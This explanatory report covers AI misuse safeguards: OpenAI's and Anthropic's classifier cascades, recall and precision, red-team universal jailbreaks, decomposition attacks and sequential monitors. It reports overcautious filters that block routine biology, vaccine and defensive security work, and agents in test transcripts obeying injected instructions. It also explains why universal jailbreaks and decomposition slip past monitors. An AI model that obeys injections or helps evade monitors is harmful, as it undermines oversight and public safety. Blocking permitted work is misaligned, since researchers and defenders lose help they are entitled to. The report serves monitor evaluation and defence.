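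For everyone else, OpenAI kept the monitor design it had introduced with GPT-5.6 in July. It also used the GPT-5.6 safeguards on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### How the monitors on GPT-5.6 fit together

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Every conversation passes through a cascade of monitors. First, a fast topic classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, without having to judge whether it is harmful. Messages on these topics go to a safety reasoner, a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It compares the model's answer with a taxonomy, a structured list of the kinds of help that could contribute to an attack, and blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category.

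If a user asks Sol why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, the topic classifier detects the subject. The safety reasoner should then block the answer, because OpenAI restricts this kind of laboratory troubleshooting even though many legitimate researchers need it. A student's question about how vaccines work would probably also trigger the topic classifier, but the safety reasoner should let the answer through. In cybersecurity, the restricted help includes large-scale vulnerability searches by AI agents and the development of chained exploits. Users in OpenAI's trusted access programmes can get some of the help that is blocked for others.

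Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers for higher-risk uses. If a classifier detects signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

As in other cascades, a false alarm at this first stage does little harm, because it delays a harmless request only for a moment. The pause also reduces a problem Anthropic had with its Constitutional Classifiers, which sometimes stopped an answer only after a harmful amount of information had appeared.

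The models' own refusals also protect against misuse. In OpenAI's biology tests, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts without help from the monitors, slightly below the 95.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This precaution is sensible because Karne found that general-purpose monitors mostly catch requests that the model would have refused anyway.

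OpenAI states that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Like Fable's falling numbers, this figure doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity was harmful. The company accepts that the stricter setting can hinder harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Recall on a deliberately hard test

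To measure recall, OpenAI built a set of difficult examples, which subject experts and its own staff checked. The set included borderline or plausibly high-risk cases based on real traffic, conversations that its investigations team wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not yet seen in real use. The results are for the whole cascade.

| What the monitors flagged | Recall in biology | Recall in cybersecurity |
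|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

In both fields, the overall figure is higher than the figure for prompts or answers alone. This suggests that OpenAI counts an example as caught if the system flags either one.

On that reading, a system that screened only prompts would miss 123 of 1,000 harmful biology examples. Screening the answers as well would cut the misses by more than half, to 52. A biology question can look innocent until the answer includes a dangerous detail, as Cunningham and colleagues also found when they began reading prompts and answers together.

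Checking answers as well as prompts helps much less in cybersecurity. Out of 1,000 harmful examples, the system would miss 251 if it checked only prompts and 194 if it checked both, so checking answers catches fewer than a quarter of the examples that the prompt check misses. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss only about 5% of examples (0.251 × 0.202 ≈ 0.05), and overall recall would be about 95%. Actual recall is 80.6%, so the checks must often fail on the same examples.

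One likely reason is that exploit code is dual-use, and the finished program contains no more information about who owns the target than the prompt does. If so, better results would require information from outside the conversation, such as the user's identity or evidence that the owner gave permission.

These percentages do not measure recall on real traffic, because recall depends on the mix of cases. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of blunt misuse requests and 60% of subtle ones would have a recall of 77.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. In practice, its recall would be 91.5% if nine in ten misuse requests were blunt, and 63.5% if nine in ten were subtle.

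OpenAI chose hard cases, so the monitors may do better against the average person who attempts misuse. But they may also do worse in practice, because the cases from real traffic and from the investigations team exclude misuse that nobody noticed. Real attackers also change their approach when a monitor blocks them, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. To measure recall on real traffic, a provider would have to know how many harmful requests it had received, including those that its monitors missed.

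OpenAI gives the recall figures without a matching false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell whether the biology monitor is better than the cybersecurity monitor or just stricter.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

Providers also look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps.

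With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak had overcome the model's refusals while barely reducing its ability. With the safeguards switched on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened them, it succeeded on 0%. Nearly all the protection in this test therefore came from the monitors. The 0% result applies only to an attack that OpenAI had already studied and defended against.

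Outside organisations also tested the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations had access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its testing.

OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks the institute had reported and took measures against them. It also promised to work further with the institute, including on more tests of the same model. The institute expects more red-teaming to turn up similar jailbreaks.

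Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts during testing. OpenAI gave them this access so that they would find weaknesses faster. The results therefore show that weaknesses existed, but not how long an outsider would need to find them. But criminals and hostile states can keep trying for much longer than a testing round lasts, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it.

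Results for GPT-6 Astra were better. OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that got around its policies and left the model able to do the task. OpenAI's own staff, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company then took measures against them.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the biology safeguards with BioTIER, its own set of harmful and harmless requests. SecureBio counted a request as refused if the system blocked it or gave an answer with no substance.

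| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution rather than a better ability to tell them apart.

SecureBio's 66.2% for Sol is also far below the 94.8% recall that OpenAI measured for the monitors on the same family of models. SecureBio's figure includes the model's own refusals, which should have raised it. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio decided which of its requests the system should refuse, so some of its "misses" may be answers that OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio noted that Sol's answers varied substantially in risk. A provider that writes both the policy and the test will tend to measure a higher score than an outsider who disagrees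 about what should be refused.

All these outside results come from OpenAI's own system cards. The testers were independent, but the company decided how to summarise their work.

### Can an imperfect monitor prevent severe harm?

OpenAI argues that its safeguards can work without catching every request, because severe harm requires a long chain of successful steps and an attacker who completes one will probably fail at another. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument with their 50-step example. In biology, OpenAI expects frequent refusals and bans to slow an attacker considerably. In cybersecurity, it expects that serious help would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the effort required of the attacker would rise exponentially.

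The argument is easy to put into numbers. If a monitor misses each harmful request with probability m, and the misses are independent, the chance that all n steps get through is:

chance of completing the chain = mⁿ

In OpenAI's hard cybersecurity test, the monitor missed 19.4% of harmful requests (m = 0.194). If misses are independent, the chance that it would miss every step of a five-step attack is 0.194⁵, or about one in 3,600, so it would stop nearly all such attacks.

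This calculation assumes that one block ends the attack, but an attacker can often reword the request and try again. If each new attempt has the same 19.4% chance of getting through, a step takes about five attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.194 ≈ 5.2). A chain of 20 steps would take about 103 attempts, and the monitor would flag 83 of them. The average number of attempts grows in proportion to the length of the chain, not exponentially.

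An account with 83 flags should be easy to notice, so the monitor can still prevent the harm if the provider suspends or restricts the account in time. Otherwise, the flags only delay a patient attacker. An attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts would be harder to catch.

A universal jailbreak undermines the argument more seriously, because if the same method gets past the monitor at every step, the misses are no longer independent. A chain of 100 steps is then hardly more likely to be caught than a chain of five, and the attacker's chance of success depends mostly on finding one such jailbreak and using it before the provider fixes it.

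Testers at the UK institute developed jailbreaks of this type, often within hours. OpenAI reports that some worked throughout long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its full abilities. In cybersecurity, then, the length of a task offered little protection against testers with privileged access to the safeguards. Because of this danger, OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for a single task.

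Another reason for OpenAI's confidence in GPT-5.6 was that, in the company's tests, Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves, though they could find vulnerabilities and write pieces of exploits. An attacker with a working jailbreak would still have had to supply much of the skill.

That reason was much weaker by September, when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level. As models take over more of the chain, an attacker has to get fewer requests past the monitor, and each miss matters more. OpenAI's threat model for Astra partly reflects this. It still prioritizes reusable attacks, but it also covers single-task failures that enable an important step towards severe harm, and users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

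The many-steps argument is more convincing for biological weapons. An attacker has to grow and handle organisms, which takes time and causes unexpected problems, so the requests for help would probably be spread over weeks or months. During that time the provider might fix the jailbreak or notice the account. The institute's finding was about cybersecurity, so it is not direct evidence that the biology safeguards fail in the same way.

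There is some evidence that monitors miss dangerous biology requests in real use. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems blocked most requests from ChatGPT users about biological weapons and poisons, but that some users received step-by-step answers a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI reportedly suspended the accounts after identifying the misuse. Getting a few dangerous answers is far from building a weapon, but the users had already learned from those answers before they were suspended.

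### Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's most detailed public case for its monitoring concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of precautions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections against misuse for these weapons meet the ASL-3 standard. The protections include classifiers that block dangerous answers, like those described in the Constitutional Classifiers research.

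The case covers only those four kinds of weapon, so it provides no assurance about cyberattacks, fraud or disinformation, which the same models could also help with. In the published report, Anthropic redacted details that could help attackers, so outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 divides the weapons threat differently. Its two weapons threat models cover chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. One deals specifically with the production of novel weapons. In the other, Anthropic considers how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how well it can fix them. This focuses on the weakest point of the many-steps argument, because a jailbreak that few people know and the company soon fixes is much less useful for a long project.

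Work on novel weapons is harder for monitors to detect. Developers can write policies and training examples about known pathogens and the known steps for producing them, but someone designing a new weapon may ask questions that resemble ordinary advanced research. That person is also more likely to be an expert who needs help with only a few difficult points, and so would make fewer requests.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its "High" level of biological risk mainly concerns a novice who wants to produce a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level concerns an expert pursuing a novel one. Its current safeguards address the High level, and it is still developing scenarios and tests for the Critical level. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports an early result of 93.5% recall on key prompts from red-teamers who attempted six tasks related to novel threats.

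A monitor can detect misuse only in the traffic it receives. Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, disclosed a large gap in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Their recall on those conversations was therefore zero, however well they did in tests. Contractors may be less likely than the public to attempt misuse, but even a very low rate could produce some harmful requests across 133 million conversations.

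The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the risk report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

Records of actual misuse offer another way to judge the safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models; the people behind the others used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Stronger safeguards on Fable may have deterred misuse, but Fable 5 had been on the market only since June, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic discovered.

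## How many harmless users does a monitor flag?

Nearly everyone who uses an AI model has a harmless purpose, so even a monitor that rarely makes mistakes can flag many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, measures how serious this problem is.

### Why most flags are false when misuse is rare

Precision depends on three quantities:

precision = R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p))

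Here R is the monitor's recall, F is its false-positive rate, and p is the share of all requests that are harmful.

Suppose a provider receives one billion requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, so p is one in a million. Suppose also that its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which is also the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged in its shadow test. The monitor would flag 950 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be 950 ÷ 500,950, or about 0.2%.

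Better recall would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct, since even perfect recall would add only 50 correct flags. The provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in a million for half of the flags to be correct.

A second stage can greatly reduce the number of false flags. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 900 true flags and 5,000 false ones remain. Precision rises to about 15%, and overall recall falls from 95% to about 90%.

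This improvement depends on the two stages making different mistakes. The only harmless requests that reach the second stage are those the first wrongly flagged, so the second may do much worse on them than on ordinary traffic. If both stages react to words such as "pathogen", the second might keep half of the false flags, and precision would be only about 0.4%. If it repeated every mistake, precision would stay at about 0.2%, and the second stage's only effect would be to lose some true flags.

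*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured false alerts from monitors for prompt injection. One detector, set to catch about 80% of attacks, produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. When 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts were real attacks.

The detector's precision also depended on the harmless test cases. With attacks again making up 2% of runs, precision was 11.7% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were deliberately difficult. A provider that tests its monitor only on easy harmless requests will therefore overestimate the monitor's precision.

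### How common is misuse?

The same monitor can be very reliable or nearly useless, depending on how common misuse is. The table shows the formula's results for the example monitor, with its recall and false-positive rate unchanged.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% |

Some researchers calculate precision at rates near the top of this table. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict an AI model's unethical actions, assumes a rate of 8%, taken from an estimate of malicious user queries. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue AI agents, uses 8.1%. At that rate, an AI judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate has precision of about 60%. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same judge's precision would be about 0.2%.

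OpenAI's estimates for ordinary ChatGPT traffic are far below 8%. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer, and used automated graders to look for violations. It estimates that out of every 100,000 turns with Sol, about 8.6 would violate its harassment policy, about 70 would contain disallowed sexual content, and about 20 would contain disallowed answers on mental health.

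These figures count the model's outputs, not users' intentions. They leave out a request for a threatening message if the model refuses it, but include a poor answer to someone in distress who intended no harm. The sample also leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and people planning a crime may be more likely to opt out.

The graders can also produce false positives. If they wrongly marked 5 of every 100,000 harmless turns as harassment, those errors would account for more than half of the 8.6. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

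The method is even less useful for the rarest and most dangerous misuse. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), an outside account of the research, puts the method's lower limit at one case in 200,000 messages. Requests for serious help with a biological weapon could easily be rarer than that.

A provider can estimate precision without knowing p by having staff review a random sample of flagged requests and count how many were harmful. This is much easier than measuring recall, but reviewers still have to judge intent from text that may be ambiguous.

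### From flagged requests to flagged users

A low false-positive rate per request can still affect many users, because people send many requests. If errors are random, the chance that a harmless user receives at least one flag in n requests is:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of 0.05% per request, the chance that a harmless user is flagged at least once is about 5% after 100 requests and 39% after 1,000. AI agents can make this many requests quickly because a single task may involve hundreds of steps, and if one step is blocked, the whole task can fail.

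In practice, errors are concentrated among certain users. A monitor may flag a virologist several times a day and never flag someone who asks for recipes. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions but blocked almost all questions about biology.

### Where to set the threshold

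Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error:

ΔR × p × cost of a miss > ΔF × (1 − p) × cost of a false flag

Here ΔR and ΔF are the increases in recall and the false-positive rate. Suppose the provider in the example lowers its threshold, which raises recall from 95% to 97% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. The monitor then catches 20 more harmful requests and flags about 500,000 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if a missed harmful request does more than 25,000 times as much harm as a false flag.

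That could well be true of a request that helps someone start a pandemic, at least if a false flag only interrupts the user briefly. It would be very hard to justify for spam. The ratio also depends on what the provider does after a flag, because a ban harms an innocent user much more than a slightly worse answer does.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose to accept many false positives in biology because it feared misuse could be catastrophic and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

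The classifier also had a "safety margin", a band of requests that Anthropic blocked even though they were very likely harmless. For the August update, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. It attributes the 85% fall in biology blocks partly to the classifier distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones more accurately. A provider can also reduce blocks just by raising the threshold, but the classifier then misses more harmful requests.

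The refusals that OpenAI trains into its models show both effects. These figures come from the company's own biology tests, with the monitors excluded.

| Model | Severe prompts answered safely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless prompts, as we would expect from a stricter threshold. GPT-5.5 was almost as safe as GPT-5.4 and refused far fewer harmless prompts, so it must have been better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Astra improved on Sol on severe prompts, with only a small increase in unnecessary refusals.

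SecureBio's outside test found that more harmless prompts were flagged for Astra than for Sol, but the benchmark is small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists 144 harmless prompts, so the difference would be about five prompts.

Companies' own counts of false positives can also leave out harmless users. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block general users from dual-use work in virology, so a vaccine researcher blocked under that policy would not count as a false positive.

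Changing the policy can therefore change the number of false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets all users search for vulnerabilities. That change helps users, but it means the reduction isn't purely a gain in accuracy. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology prompts, points out that companies' claims of fewer false refusals on scientific tasks have no shared evidence base.

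### Who bears the errors

Biologists have some of the best-documented complaints. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. In one routine task, a scientist wants to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin.

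The systems refused between 7% and 74% of attempts at routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of attempts at hazardous ones. Nearly all the systems refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, not the models. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine attempts, while the model refused only 4%.

Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the surface wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because a stricter system will refuse more of everything. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is stronger evidence. A second monitor that also judged mainly by wording would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

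The test was designed to be difficult for the filters, though. The researchers kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks and hid the danger in data files, while the routine tasks often contained alarming words. They also don't consider the routine tasks perfectly safe, so some of these refusals may reflect a deliberately cautious policy.

Individual users have described how such blocks affect their work. The bioengineer Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience with leading AI models as "one of frustration" in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary of the study by LatchBio, one of the companies behind it. A researcher with a deadline says in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, that a biology block stopped Codex, the company's coding agent, after they left it to work overnight. Asking for just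 the permitted part of the answer produced the same warning.

Some blocked users switch to another model. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a vaccine researcher describes getting help from the Chinese model DeepSeek after another model declined. The researcher asks whether the safeguard had reduced the risk or just sent users to a system with different rules. A malicious user could switch too, so the benefit of a block depends partly on how capable the alternatives are.

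In cybersecurity, mistaken flags heavily affect people who defend networks, because they often need to write a small exploit to check whether a flaw is dangerous. In OpenAI's test of defensive work, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's arrangement for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue largely solves the problem for defenders who have access, but those without it get very little help.

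These interruptions also affect which products people choose. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Classifiers also affect people who test AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards disrupted independent tests of Fable 5, whose score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Because these are exam questions, the drop suggests that the classifiers were reacting to the subject rather than to any sign of harmful intent.

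### What wrongly flagged users can do

Users first need to know that a safeguard has affected their answer. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards, specifically those concerning the development of advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and made them visible after AI researchers criticised the decision. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

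The mildest remedy is to have a weaker model answer, which OpenAI offers as a retry and Anthropic usually does automatically. This is much better than no answer, but the user still gets a somewhat worse one. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The two sets of tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss in quality.

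A weaker model also doesn't help users whose accounts the provider has closed. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It can restrict an account or invite the user to apply for trusted access before it bans them. These steps matter when precision is low, because most of the people affected will have done nothing wrong.

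Banned users can appeal. Anthropic published figures on appeals for the second half of 2024 in *Platform Security* (2025) and for the first half of 2026 in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported the number of bans, and the campaign group No AI Lockout reproduces the company's figures on appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
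|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them.

These numbers don't measure the precision of misuse monitors. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from an unsupported country. And one person can lose many accounts, especially in organised attempts to copy a model's abilities through thousands of fake accounts.

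The figures give a rough idea of how many bans might be mistaken. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed, and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, the 42,000 overturned bans would be all the mistakes, or about 0.4% of the total. If mistakes were as common among people who didn't appeal as among those who did, about 1.2 million bans would be mistakes. The second figure is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some harmless users don't appeal either, and No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence".

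## Can a monitor detect harm that is spread over many requests?

A monitor can often detect harm spread over many requests if it reads the requests together. But it usually covers only one conversation, account or company, and people can spread a harmful task across several.

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combining the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

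### Why a monitor of single messages misses it

A monitor that judges one message at a time has to treat everyone who sends the same message alike. If it flags requests for cover letters, it flags many honest applicants, and if it doesn't, it misses the people who want the letters for fraud. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the message doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups.

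Brown and colleagues measured the problem with AUC (area under the curve), a common score for monitors. It is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

Suppose three harmful cases score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 2. Pairing each harmful case with each harmless one gives six pairs. The harmful case scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

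The researchers wrote difficult biology questions that well-guarded models refuse, then tested Llama Guard 3 on versions disguised by a jailbreak or by decomposition. Its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for decomposition. Retraining the classifier on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, so decomposition remained harder to detect even when the defender had examples of the attacks to train on.

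Decomposition also helped attackers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A weak open-weight model did little better than guessing on its own, but got 50.6% right when it used decomposition to get help from GPT-5. The gain shrank when the attacker started with a better model. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, got 73% right by itself, and help from GPT-5 added nothing. Catching decomposition therefore matters most when the guarded model is much more capable than the models anyone can download.

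### Reading the conversation as it grows

A sequential monitor reads the whole conversation so far each time a message arrives and judges where the requests are heading. To see why this can work, suppose that one user in a million is an attacker who needs three pieces of information, and that one harmless user in a thousand asks for each piece.

| Pieces requested | Harmless users per million who ask for them | Attackers per million | Chance that the user is an attacker |
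|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All three | 0.001 | 1 | 99.9% |

The table is based on the assumption that a harmless user who wants one piece is no more likely than anyone else to want the others. In reality, people who want one piece are more likely to want the others too. If 100 users in a million are security professionals who need all three pieces, the chance that someone who asks for all three is an attacker falls to about 1%. Reading more of the conversation works best when few legitimate users need the same combination of pieces, and it doesn't solve the problem of dual-use work.

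*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a prominent sequential monitor. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads the growing list of user messages and tool results, but not the agent's replies. After each new item, a language model estimates the probability that the list as a whole is malicious. Chen and colleagues tried nine versions of the model's instructions. In some, they asked only for the probability, while in others they added categories of harm or worked examples. In one version, they asked for up to five guesses about the user's goal and based the score on the most harmful guess.

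Chen and colleagues built DecomposedHarm to test these monitors. It is a collection of harmful agent tasks rewritten as sequences of innocent-looking requests, which people checked. They found that sequential monitors stayed effective even with cheap models, but unrelated harmless requests in the same conversation made the overall aim harder to recognise.

Cheap models matter because rereading is expensive. If a conversation has n messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once reads n messages. One that rereads everything at each step reads:

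1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

For 30 messages, that is 465, or 15.5 times as many. Pramod and colleagues find that the gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because many monitors give a score only after certain messages.

### A test on 6,200 conversations

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark from October 2026 tests monitors on both decomposition and prompt injection. It contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work:

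- 1,165 are based on DecomposedHarm, about half of them harmful.
- 582 are harder versions of the harmful ones, with harmless requests mixed in.
- 2,828 contain a prompt injection in a tool result, such as an email. The agent obeys it in 1,881 of them and ignores it in the rest.
- 1,644 are copies of harmful decompositions in which the agent refuses at some point.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen use a general language model with various instructions, and three use classifiers trained for safety screening. The table shows four of the fourteen, all run on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

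| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, decomposition | Harmful decompositions flagged | First flag at the right time, decomposition | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message; judges the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation; judges the content of the requests | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation; judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
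| Suspicious quotes picked from the conversation; judges the agent | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

The monitor that judges content did best on decomposition but no better than guessing on prompt injection, because every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, even when the agent ignores it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction therefore gives a high score whether or not the agent obeyed. Judging the agent's action works for both threats because it tests whether the agent obeyed, and it is almost as accurate on decomposition as judging content.

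The first row is more surprising because a monitor that reads only the agent's latest message reached an AUC of 0.90 on decomposition, which shouldn't be possible if every step looks harmless. But many of the test's harmful transcripts include steps that are suspicious in themselves, such as logging in to a company's website with an employee's password. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well monitors detect decompositions in which every step is ordinary.

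### Flags that come too early

AUC also overstates how well these monitors work because it ignores timing. It uses a transcript's highest score at any point, so an alarm over the opening message counts as much as one raised just before the damage. Pramod and colleagues therefore also check whether the first flag falls within the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completed act. The window is typically ten messages long in decompositions and two in prompt injections.

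By this measure, the best monitor succeeded in 50% of harmful decompositions, and in 54% with a second language model, Qwen3.6 27B. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the results on the main model by about 12 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Of the 21 that the researchers inspected, one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. When they also accepted flags up to four messages before the window, the monitors' scores rose by 14 to 27 points.

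Flagging a real attacker early is not much of a failure if the provider aims to prevent harm. The bigger worry is that a monitor that flags preparation will also flag harmless users who do similar things. A 10% limit on false positives hides much of this problem, since Anthropic's production system flags only 0.05% of exchanges. At a 2% limit, only one of six pairings of a main monitor design with an attack type still had a usable threshold. In the other five, the monitor gave the maximum score to so many harmless transcripts that even its strictest threshold exceeded the limit.

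The monitors also handled refusals poorly. With most of the language models tested, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitor that judges content usually scored the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. That makes sense for a monitor meant to stop the agent, but a provider that investigates accounts might want these flags, since the user did ask for something harmful and may try again.

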